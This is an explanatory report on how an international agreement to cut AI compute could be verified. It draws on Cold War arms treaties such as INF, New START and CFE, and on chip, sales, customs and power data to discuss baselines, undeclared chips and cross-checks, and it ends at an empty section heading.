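# Verifying cuts in AI compute and the role of routine reporting

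## What is an agreed cut in AI compute, and what would need checking?

AI compute is the processing capacity that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. An agreed cut in AI compute is a commitment by two or more parties, usually imagined as states, to reduce their holdings of that capacity by a stated amount. The idea is borrowed from arms reduction treaties, in which each side gives up weapons on condition that the other does the same and that each can check the other's cuts. No government had publicly agreed to such a cut in AI compute by 20 November 2026, so how to verify one is still a design question.

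### Chips, data centers and H100-equivalents

Training an AI system and running it afterward, which is called inference, both consist mostly of arithmetic that can be done in parallel. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for this work. Any agreement would have to define which processors count, since otherwise it would cover every laptop. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about fast AI progress, includes only chips that perform above a threshold set just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021.

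Operators usually install AI chips in large data centers, which supply the power, cooling and fast networking that the chips need. Counting data centers would be a poor substitute for counting chips. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the most dangerous AI development, recommends tracking chips because many data centers train no AI and the narrow supply chain for chips is easier to secure.

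Chips differ in power, so a count needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI trends, uses the H100-equivalent. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. For each type of chip, Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

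Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ and $r_i$ is the peak rate of each one. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The unit is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for what chips do in practice. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that such figures measure theoretical maximums and become less comparable as chip designs diversify. This would matter under an agreement because a party that could choose which chips to give up would choose those that fall furthest short of their specifications.

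An H100-equivalent measures capacity, the rate at which a chip can work. The total work done is a separate quantity. If $N$ identical chips each have a peak rate of $r$ operations per second and run for $t$ seconds at an average fraction $u$ of that peak, the total in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) is

$$W = N \times r \times u \times t$$

At the same utilisation, 100,000 chips running for 100 days do as much work as 50,000 chips running for 200 days. Halving a party's chips therefore doubles the time its largest possible training run takes, but it does not forbid any particular run or remove models the party has already trained.

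It can also be unclear whose chips they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* separates the compute AI developers use from the compute they own. This difference matters politically. Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas* reports that Chinese firms had been renting computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere that ran on US hardware barred from export to China. An agreement would have to settle whether to count such chips under the country where they are located, the owner's country or the renter's, and whether to count chips that are still in their boxes.

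### Why some people want a cut and others oppose one

The most far-reaching proposals come from people who fear that AI will become too capable for anyone to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies made a milder request in July 2026. According to IFP, a US think tank, they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, which need not involve fewer chips.

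Others have more everyday reasons. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) lists electricity use, lost jobs, cyberattacks and the concentration of political control, and cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The poll was about speed, though, and someone who wants slower AI may not want working chips destroyed.

These proposals target compute because outsiders can see and count it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief by independent scientists, observes that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical, measurable and made by very few firms. Fewer chips should also mean slower progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete to growth in compute, and projects substantial delays in some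 cases when compute grows more slowly. But Barnett (2025) points out that more efficient algorithms also raise capability, so a party left with half its chips could make up some of the loss through better software.

Opponents mostly argue from competition. President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that any slowdown in building US data centers would affect the country's lead in AI, Gulf News reported. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he had rejected a slower pace of development in September, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. It adds that the executive who had proposed the slower pace conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be out of reach. A cut would also cost money, because a chip that could train a dangerous system can serve paying customers just as well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that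 governments may find the checking overly intrusive, and that even basic facts about location and capacity could reveal strategic secrets.

Governments have so far agreed to much less than a cut in AI compute. In September 2026 the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would not affect competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*).

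The US restrictions on Chinese access to chips, which Washington tightened in the same week, limit compute, but the US imposes them unilaterally. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) lists the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would temporarily pause advanced AI development, among several bills under consideration in Congress. The fullest description of a US-Chinese slowdown is a scenario, *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction.

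### Four commitments that need different evidence

Suppose a state declares 10 million H100-equivalents and agrees to cut them by 50 percent within a year. These figures are invented, and for simplicity, each chip counts as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch launched its database, so this state would be one of the major AI powers.

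"Cutting compute" could mean several things for this state. If it promises to destroy 5 million chips, verifiers need evidence that the destruction took place. Inspectors could read the chips' serial numbers, count them and watch them being shredded. They wouldn't need to return afterwards, which is why some advocates of a US-Chinese deal would have each country simply destroy a fraction of its chips. If the state disables chips instead, inspectors would have to come back, because someone may repair them. Even a perfect record of destruction doesn't show how many chips the state still has.

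A cap on total holdings covers every chip the state possesses, so checking it would require searching for undeclared chips as well as counting declared ones. If the cap were 5 million, inspectors could correctly count 5 million chips at declared sites while another million sat in a warehouse that the state never mentioned. Nuclear inspectors have long faced this problem. At declared facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), they take measurements, verify the layout and keep the site under surveillance. To find secret facilities, they rely on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own limited information, and then investigate the suspect sites.

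To check a limit on growth, verifiers would use evidence from factories and shipments. If the state may keep its 10 million chips and add at most 1 million a year, for example, they would want records of chips made, imported and delivered. They could do much of this work without knowing the starting stock, because the limit is a fixed number of chips, but they would need that baseline if the limit were 10 percent a year. The work is easier because a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

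Restrictions on use leave every chip in place. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from AI Futures Project for regulating American companies, includes one option that would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. If the same rule applied to the state with 10 million chips, it would leave at most 500,000 for everything else. A count of the chips would be the same whether or not the state complied, since most chips that run AI can also train it.

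The evidence therefore has to come from the computing itself. *Article VII*, a draft treaty article on chip use from If Anyone Builds It, lists on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, declarations of what the chips are computing, and reruns of declared work at the inspectorate's own facility. Even with these checks, a definition can leave loopholes. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could pass off development work as customer service by having an outside customer generate training data on its chips and send the data back. The group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside.

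Among these commitments, the ones that are easier to check preserve less of AI's value. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that, at the extreme, governments could in theory stop the development of human-level AI at any time by seizing or destroying every chip capable of training, but they would lose the benefits of AI along with the risks. An agreement that permits some uses and bars others keeps more of the benefits, but to check it, outsiders must learn much more about what goes on inside the data center.

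### Four tasks for the verifiers

The example combines destruction with a cap. The state removes 5 million chips within the year, and afterwards it may hold no more than 5 million. Checking this takes four tasks:

1. Establish the baseline, meaning the agreed count from which the cut starts. Verifiers have to test whether the state really holds the 10 million chips that it declared.
2. Confirm removal. They need proof that 5 million real chips have gone for good, and that nobody swapped them for dummies or quietly shipped them to another site.
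3. Detect undeclared compute, the chips within the agreement's scope that the state left out of its declaration.
4. Prevent replacement, by watching for new chips that would lift the state back above its ceiling.

Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose the state hides 1 million chips and truthfully declares its other 10 million. It then destroys 5 million while inspectors watch and find nothing wrong. It ends the year with 6 million chips, 20 percent over the ceiling of 5 million. A hidden stock matters more when the cut is deeper. After a 90 percent cut, the same hidden million would leave the state with twice as many chips as it is allowed.

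A state could also cheat by declaring too much. If 2 million of its 10 million declared chips are broken, it can scrap those and 3 million working ones. It then meets the ceiling of 5 million but has given up only 37.5 percent of its working compute. How serious this is depends on whether the other side wanted a lower ceiling or an equal sacrifice.

A state could quickly undo the cut by adding new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A state that kept adding chips at that rate would go from 5 million back to 10 million in less than eight months.

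### Verification, routine reporting and notification

Verification means gathering evidence and judging whether a party is keeping an agreement. Routine reporting means supplying information on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. In the example, the state might send a table every three months showing how many chips it holds at each site. A notification is a message tied to an event. For instance, the state might have to announce 30 days ahead that it will move 200,000 chips to the place where it destroys them.

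Reports and notifications both come from the party being checked. The UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight and verification. The board still expects any system to begin with modest tools, including self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify, because sophisticated checks built into the chips would take a few years to develop and spread.

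Suppose that the state's first report lists 10 million chips, its second lists 8.8 million, and its notifications in between announce the destruction of 1.2 million. The figures agree, but this is evidence of little more than consistent bookkeeping, since a dishonest official could have made them up. But the second report also assigns 50,000 chips to a particular building. If an inspector counts only 40,000 there, the state must explain the discrepancy, which the inspector could not have found without a reported figure to compare with the count.

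A company that supplies computing power can also make the comparison. Under an arrangement that the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls promising, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the supplier would verify the notification before granting access. The supplier knows what the developer has asked it to provide, so the check would not rely only on the developer's word.

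## How did arms reduction treaties combine inspections with routine reporting?

Reported figures help a verifier most when someone can check them. American, Soviet and European negotiators built the main arms reduction treaties of the late Cold War on that idea. Each side declared its weapons, sent notifications when the figures changed, and admitted the other side's inspectors to a limited number of sites. The treaties differed a good deal in how much inspection they allowed during the reductions and afterwards.

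### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, along with the launchers and support equipment, within three years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). Neither side could possess any after that, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text*.

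The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles and the places where they kept them. Inspectors checked those lists in 1988 through baseline inspections, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says established the size and location of each country's forces. They then watched the missiles being destroyed and made close-out inspections at sites that no longer had missiles. They also monitored a missile factory in each country around the clock.

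The treaty also allowed short-notice inspections, which a team had to announce only 16 hours before it arrived in the country. International Information Programs, a US government information service, lists the quotas as 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for another five. Each side could therefore make 185 of these visits. Of those, 125 fell in the ten years after the deadline for destroying the last missile, even though the treaty left none to count by then.

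Many of the American missiles were based in Western Europe, so the United States needed a separate agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain before Soviet inspectors could enter the bases there. A cut in AI compute would need a similar agreement with any country where another party keeps chips in data centers.

INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, but the treaty stayed in force, and each side then relied on satellites and other intelligence. After accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile, the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, as Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* records. The short-notice inspections had covered only sites designated in the treaty, so even if they had continued, they could easily have missed a new missile somewhere else.

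### START I and New START

The two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I (1991) and New START (2010), left both countries with large arsenals, so inspectors had to check numbers. The *New START Treaty* gave each side seven years to come down to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead toward the limit, however many it could carry.

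Under START I, each side could make 28 short-notice inspections a year, in four categories. Up to ten a year, and no more than two at any one base, could be used to check warheads. In these, the host had to demonstrate that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. After an exercise that sent mobile missiles out of their bases, the other side could also pick up to 40 percent of those bases at random and check that the launchers had returned or that the host could account for them.

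New START required more routine reporting. The parties updated a shared database every six months and notified each other of changes in between. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier, so inspectors could compare it with its database entry. Other rules made the entries easier to check. Each side could keep its weapons only at listed kinds of facility and had to complete any move between facilities within 30 days. A launcher in the wrong place was therefore a violation even if the side's totals were within the treaty's limits. The parties also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing ("national technical means") or hide weapons from them.

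Inspectors could make 18 visits a year, with 32 hours' notice. Ten of these, called Type One, were to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could count warheads. The other eight, called Type Two, covered weapons that were not deployed, facilities a party said it had stopped using, and weapons it said it had converted or destroyed. Checks on the cuts counted toward the same yearly limit as other checks, and that limit did not change after the 2018 deadline for reductions.

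The fall from 28 visits under START I to 18 under New START caused some argument. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that a Type One inspection combined two START I inspections in one trip. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that New START covered only 35 Russian sites, compared with 70 sites in four former Soviet republics under START I, and quotes Admiral Mullen's claim that there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility" as before. If each trip counts once, the rate rose only from 0.40 visits per site (28 visits to 70 sites) to 0.51 (18 visits to 35 sites). It doubles only if the 18 new inspections count as 28 old ones. The number of sites matters as much as the number of visits, so a country whose AI chips sit in a few very large data centers would be easier to inspect than one that spreads them out.

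### The CFE Treaty: separate rules for the cut and for what remained

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) bears most directly on whether to confine intrusive checks to the cut itself. NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed it in November 1990. The text published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) limits battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and combat helicopters. Its *Protocol on Inspection* has one set of rules for observing reductions and another for inspecting the forces that remain.

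A government that wanted to scrap tanks had to tell all the other parties at least 15 days ahead where and when it would do the work, roughly how many tanks were involved, which units they came from and what method it would use. Each notification covered 30 to 90 days, and any other party could send inspectors during that time with 96 hours' notice. The host could not refuse them, and no quota applied, though it did not have to admit more than one team at a time to each site.

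The inspectors could stay for the whole period. Before the work began, they could record the tanks' serial numbers or add their own marks, then check for these on the remains afterwards. The host kept a register of serial numbers and dates at the site, and left the remains available for at least three days after the period ended. Within seven days of finishing, it notified everyone of the final numbers. The inspectors had very generous access, but only to the site and tanks the host had chosen.

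The protocol limited the number of inspections of the remaining forces to a percentage of each country's "objects of verification", which were mostly brigades, air regiments, storage sites and airfields that held weapons limited by the treaty. For a country with 200 of these objects and no foreign forces on its soil, the rules worked out as follows.

| Period | Length | Visits it had to accept | Challenge inspections among them, at most |
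|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the baseline | First 120 days | 40 | 6 |
| Reductions | Next three years | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| Checking the new level | Next 120 days | 40 | 6 |
| Afterwards | Rest of the treaty's life | 30 a year | About 7 a year |

These figures exclude visits to reduction sites. The quota allowed about six times as many visits per day in each of the 120-day windows as during the reductions. According to an official commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, the quota began high so that parties could test each other's declared holdings. It fell during the reductions because inspectors were already watching the destruction, with no limit on those visits, and it rose again so that they could confirm that everyone had reached their ceilings.

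So the negotiators treated the two kinds of inspection as partial substitutes for only three years. They always allowed some visits to the remaining forces, and the permanent quota for these visits was 50% higher than the quota during the cut.

Visits to remaining forces also came with less warning. A team gave 36 hours' notice of its arrival in the country and named its first site between one and 16 hours after landing. The host then had nine hours to get it there, or 15 in difficult terrain. At the site, the escorts told the team how many weapons were present and had to explain any difference from the last report. They said where any missing tanks had gone, or where any extra ones had come from and how long they would stay. If the discrepancy was more than 15 percent, the team could go next to the place the tanks had gone to or come from.

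Once inside, the inspectors had limited rights. The escorts could keep them out of any room whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two meters wide. They could also refuse to open a container with any dimension under two meters, although they had to declare whether it held any of the weapons covered. These limits hardly weakened the inspections, because a tank does not fit through such a door. A typical server rack is about 60 centimeters wide, so an agreement on AI compute that copied the rule would put nearly every rack off limits.

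Challenge inspections were for places outside the declared sites. A team could name an area of up to 65 square kilometers, and the host had two hours to accept or refuse. If it refused, it had to offer "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no limited weapons, and the request did not count against the quota. Some of the equipment the treaty limited could be inspected only this way, so a government could refuse any inspection of it. For example, according to the official commentary, tanks belonging to naval infantry counted toward the limits, but their units were not objects of verification.

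By the end of March 1995, eight months before the deadline, the NATO countries had made 90 percent of their reductions and the eastern countries 70 percent. Germany, which had inherited East Germany's army, spent more than 100 million marks on its share. It met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies, which had their own ceilings. A similar rule for AI chips would let a party comply by shipping them to a friendly country, where they would stay in use unless that country also had a ceiling.

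### Reporting without cuts, and a cut without inspections

European governments also report on their forces under an arrangement that requires no reductions. The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last fully revised in 2011, commits OSCE members to exchange data on their forces every year and announce large exercises at least 42 days in advance. The threshold for ground forces is 9,000 troops. The commitment is political and not legally binding.

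The Vienna Document also allows visits, but few of them. Other states can inspect a country's territory up to three times a year to look for unannounced activity. They can also make evaluation visits to check whether a unit matches its report, with one visit a year for every 60 units, up to a maximum of 15. A country with 200 units would receive four evaluation visits, compared with the 30 visits in the last row of the CFE table. The lower rate suits the document's purpose, which is to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. The document sets no ceiling on tanks, so an inspector who found ten extra would have caught a false report but not a breach of a limit.

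The 2002 Moscow Treaty committed the United States and Russia to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012. It set up no inspections or data exchange of its own, and the two countries did not agree on how to count a warhead. They relied on START I, which was still in force. START I expired in December 2009 and New START took effect in February 2011, so for 14 months neither side could inspect the other. New START also ended the Moscow Treaty at that point, as Atomic Archive's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START)* notes. Both countries still made the reductions, which is evidence that governments sometimes cut without a dedicated way to check. But both had already planned to shrink their arsenals, and it is doubtful that either side in an AI race would want fewer chips anyway.

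### What continued when inspections stopped

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. For nearly three more years, the two governments kept exchanging the data and notifications the treaty required, but neither could send its own inspectors to count the warheads on a particular missile.

In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. It stopped sending treaty data but said it would stay within the limits and keep announcing launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own treaty data in response and also continued the launch notifications. Both sides wanted these notifications whatever happened to the cuts, because they lower the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack. They do not show how many warheads are in silos. In January 2025 the US government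 reported that it could not certify Russian compliance and that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

The treaty allowed an extension of at most five years, which the parties used in 2021. It expired in February 2026 without a successor, and its limits lapsed. The launch agreement remained in force because it was a separate document.

Much the same happened in Europe, where Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in December 2007 and ended inspections and CFE data exchanges for its forces. It still supplied figures under the less demanding Vienna Document for more than a decade after that. War damaged the CFE Treaty more than diplomatic disputes did. Parties did not scrap weapons that gave them an advantage in a conflict, and while the fighting went on, nobody could verify the reductions they did make.

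### A score for verification

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify* (2026), asked whether governments have designed stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. During a two-day research sprint, they scored 31 agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. Each agreement received a score from 0 to 100 based on six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
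- the depth of access that inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent or come from the parties
- whether inspections are automatic, or a party can delay or refuse them
- provisions on national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The team gave a weight of 2.0 each to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and 1.5 each to automatic inspection and phase coverage. It gave less weight to independence and national technical means because it sees them as institutional architecture that does not directly verify anything.

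START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.82. On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk treaties.

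The choice of weights can change such a result. For example, if only two of the variables counted, and counted equally, a treaty that scored 80 for access and 20 for independence would tie at 50 with one that scored 20 and 80. If access counted double, they would score 60 and 40, a gap of 20 points, which is more than the difference between high-risk and low-risk treaties. The real scores may be less sensitive to the weights, since a treaty that is strong on one variable is often strong on others. Readers can also change the weights in the team's online tool. Still, START I's lead of less than two points over New START is too small to mean much.

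Reweighting doesn't help if the variables miss something. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17.35, although it lets its main parties inspect any station on the continent at any time, which is freer access than the CFE Treaty gave. The scores also measure only what negotiators wrote down, so New START still scores 56.84 even though nobody inspected anything under it in its last six years.

Wan and colleagues explain the high scores mainly by politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand checks of each other, whereas treaties with many members tend to have weaker verification even when the weapons are just as dangerous. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had several parties and only one of them accepted the inspections. Still, the explanation is plausible for the three US-Russian treaties that scored highest, and it suggests that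 a compute agreement between the United States and China would have stronger verification than one with fifty members.

For AI, the team expects reporting and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to systems or training data. This is a judgment about what governments will accept. It is hard to reconcile with the team's view, in the same article, that verification works best when it prioritizes depth of access and inspections that a party cannot easily block.

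### How far AI chips resemble tanks and missiles

Some of the treaties' practical methods carry over easily to AI chips. The chips have serial numbers, a party can announce their destruction 15 days ahead, and inspectors can mark them and look for the marks afterwards. The larger differences between chips and weapons are in what they are for, how long they last and who owns them.

A party that secretly keeps an AI chip can go on earning money from it, whereas a surplus tank earns nothing and the main cost of giving it up is cutting it apart. Civilian use also makes chips harder to spot. A mobile missile launcher outside its permitted area was suspicious in itself, but a truckload of AI chips headed to a commercial data center is normal trade. Nuclear material accounting, which tracks uranium and plutonium through civilian plants, is a closer model in this respect than any of the missile treaties.

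Military equipment also changes slowly. New START's list of existing American missiles included the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. A baseline count of such weapons stays roughly accurate for years, so an update every six months is enough. If AI compute kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, the stock would grow by 73 percent between two six-monthly reports, and almost fortyfold over the 40 months that CFE countries had to make their reductions. If negotiators used the CFE calendar for AI compute, their baseline would be far out of date before the cuts were complete, unless they also froze or tracked new supply from the first day.

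The arms treaties mostly dealt with armed forces, which do what their governments order. Companies own most AI chips, so a government would need laws to make them report, admit foreign inspectors and give up property, and it would probably have to compensate them. There are precedents for applying treaties to private companies. Soviet inspectors spent years at the gate of a privately owned missile plant in Magna, Utah, under the INF Treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to collect declarations from commercial chemical plants and to open many of them to international inspectors. But the Utah plant belonged to a defense contractor whose customer was the US government. A cloud company rents its chips to thousands of customers, many of them foreign, who have never agreed to let a rival state's officials near their data.

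## How could each side establish how much compute the other has?

Under an agreed cut, each government would first declare the AI chips that the agreement covers. Because companies own most of those chips, officials would have to assemble the list from company inventories. A handful of companies could supply most of the American list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. The other side would then check the listed chips and look for any that were left out.

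### What a declaration would contain

A usable declaration needs at least seven pieces of information about each group of chips. The examples here are invented.

| Field | Example | What verifiers could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Nvidia B300 | Convert the count into H100-equivalents |
| Quantity | 48,000 | Compare it with purchase records and a count on site |
| Identifier | A serial number for each chip | Spot a chip that appears twice, or reappears after its supposed destruction |
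| Owner | Cloud company A, which rents to developer B | Decide whose ceiling applies |
| Location | Building 3, with coordinates | Send inspectors and examine satellite images |
| Operating status | Installed and running | Compare it with power use, and set aside broken or boxed chips |
| Date | Midnight on 1 March | Compare all sites at the same moment |

Epoch AI already publishes much of this information for individual sites, mostly as estimates. Its *Google Omaha* gives the data center's owner, likely user, operating status, four chip types, power capacity and an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, but the owner would still have to provide serial numbers. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives reports that smugglers duplicated servers' serial numbers to get past inspections, so verifiers would want to match each number with the manufacturer's records.

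A chip can be owned by a company in one country, located in a second and used by a company from a third. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in November 2026 that Chinese firms rent about a fifth of their compute abroad. Nearly all of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants is in three data centers in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's, according to its *FAQ*, so a baseline that did the same would leave the rented fifth out of China's total.

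A count of chips depends on whether it includes those in transit or storage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts a chip once the vendor has delivered it to an immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and weeks or months can then pass before the chip runs in a data center. It leaves out finished chips that the vendor has not sold. If one side declared only running chips and the other also counted those in storage, their baselines would not be comparable.

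Both sides need to declare their compute as of the same date because the largest sites grow quickly. On 1 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised the figure for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents because new capacity had come online. Two accurate declarations made a week apart could differ by about 250,000 H100-equivalents at one site.

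### How undeclared chips distort a cut

Hidden chips matter more after a deeper cut, and a short formula gives the size of the effect. Let $S$ be the stock that a party declares, $U$ the stock it leaves out, and $r$ the fraction it agrees to cut. The party is supposed to end with $(1-r)S$. If it cuts only from its declared stock, it ends with $(1-r)S + U$. As a share of the intended level, the excess is

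$$\frac{(1-r)S + U - (1-r)S}{(1-r)S} = \frac{U}{(1-r)S}$$

If a party declares 10 million H100-equivalents and hides another 500,000, a 50 percent cut in its declared compute leaves it with 5.5 million instead of 5 million, or 10 percent more than intended. A 90 percent cut leaves it with 1.5 million instead of 1 million, or 50 percent more than intended.

Negotiators could also use the formula in reverse to work out how accurate the baseline has to be. If they will tolerate an excess of 10 percent, the hidden stock can be at most 5 percent of the declared stock for a 50 percent cut, and 1 percent for a 90 percent cut. A deep cut therefore needs a much more accurate baseline than a shallow one.

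Official sales figures already place many smuggled chips in the wrong country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. Indictments and investigative reporting directly support an amount close to the low end. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. If China declared only the other two thirds and halved that amount, it would end up with twice as much compute as intended.

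China might well declare the smuggled chips, since the agreement would cover how many chips it has, not how it got them. But an honest list with serial numbers would help American prosecutors trace the sellers. The parties would probably need to agree in advance that nobody could use a declaration as evidence in an export control case.

### Testing a declaration against other records

Verifiers could calculate roughly what a country ought to have and compare the result with what it declares:

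$$\text{expected stock} = \text{produced} + \text{imported} - \text{exported} - \text{scrapped}$$

A gap would not prove cheating, but the declaring party would have to account for it.

Production records would give the first term. If a chipmaker does not publish its output, verifiers can estimate the maximum from its supply of parts. Most advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China, so Epoch AI used the memory Huawei could obtain to estimate that it would make 1.5 million chips in 2026: 750,000 with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 with memory from foreign stockpiles and earlier smuggling, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number, but the match is weaker evidence than it appears because the 750,000 figure came from another press report about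 Huawei's plans. Verifiers could do the same calculation much more reliably with access to the memory makers' delivery records.

Sales records allow a similar check. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by splitting the company's AI chip revenue among the chip models on sale and dividing each share by an average price. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The comparison is not fully independent, because Epoch AI had already raised its Hopper price estimates partly in response to his figures.

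The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 2 percent too low, but not in compute, because a Blackwell chip is much more powerful. If each Blackwell equals about 2.5 H100s, as the B300 does in Epoch AI's data, the model's compute total is about 7 percent too low. That is a good result for outsiders working from published accounts, but on a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents the error would be 700,000, more than the hidden stock in the example above.

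For Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, Epoch AI could start from unit sales in the annual report and check its 2024 estimate against sales to the company's largest customer. That customer, which many observers believe is ByteDance, accounted for 79 percent of revenue that year. Independent reporting put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 chips, or 80 percent of the roughly 25,000 that Epoch AI estimates Cambricon sold. A company that wanted to falsify its output would have to keep its accounts consistent with those of its customers and suppliers.

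When one country ships goods to another, the first records an export and the second an import. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares these records for servers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. At $35,000 per H100, a typical list price for one installed in a server, that would be about 90,000 H100s. But the gap could also have other causes, since countries often classify goods in transit differently. Customs data also don't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

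Electricity records help most with large facilities. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest measuring the energy that reaches a data center and using it to estimate the amount of computation. They warn that coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

The conversion from power to compute depends heavily on which chips the building contains. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt and that Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China, has about 270. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Wuhu by 45 percent, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. It had assumed that the site contained about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but it now lists about 173,000 chips of four types. Nearly half of them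 are H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On the same day Epoch AI cut its figure for another Huawei site, Horinger, by 9 percent.

Analysts outside the building may have to estimate the power as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looks at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI used the visible cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Meter readings from the utility would remove that source of error but would not identify the chips.

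### How much the estimates disagree

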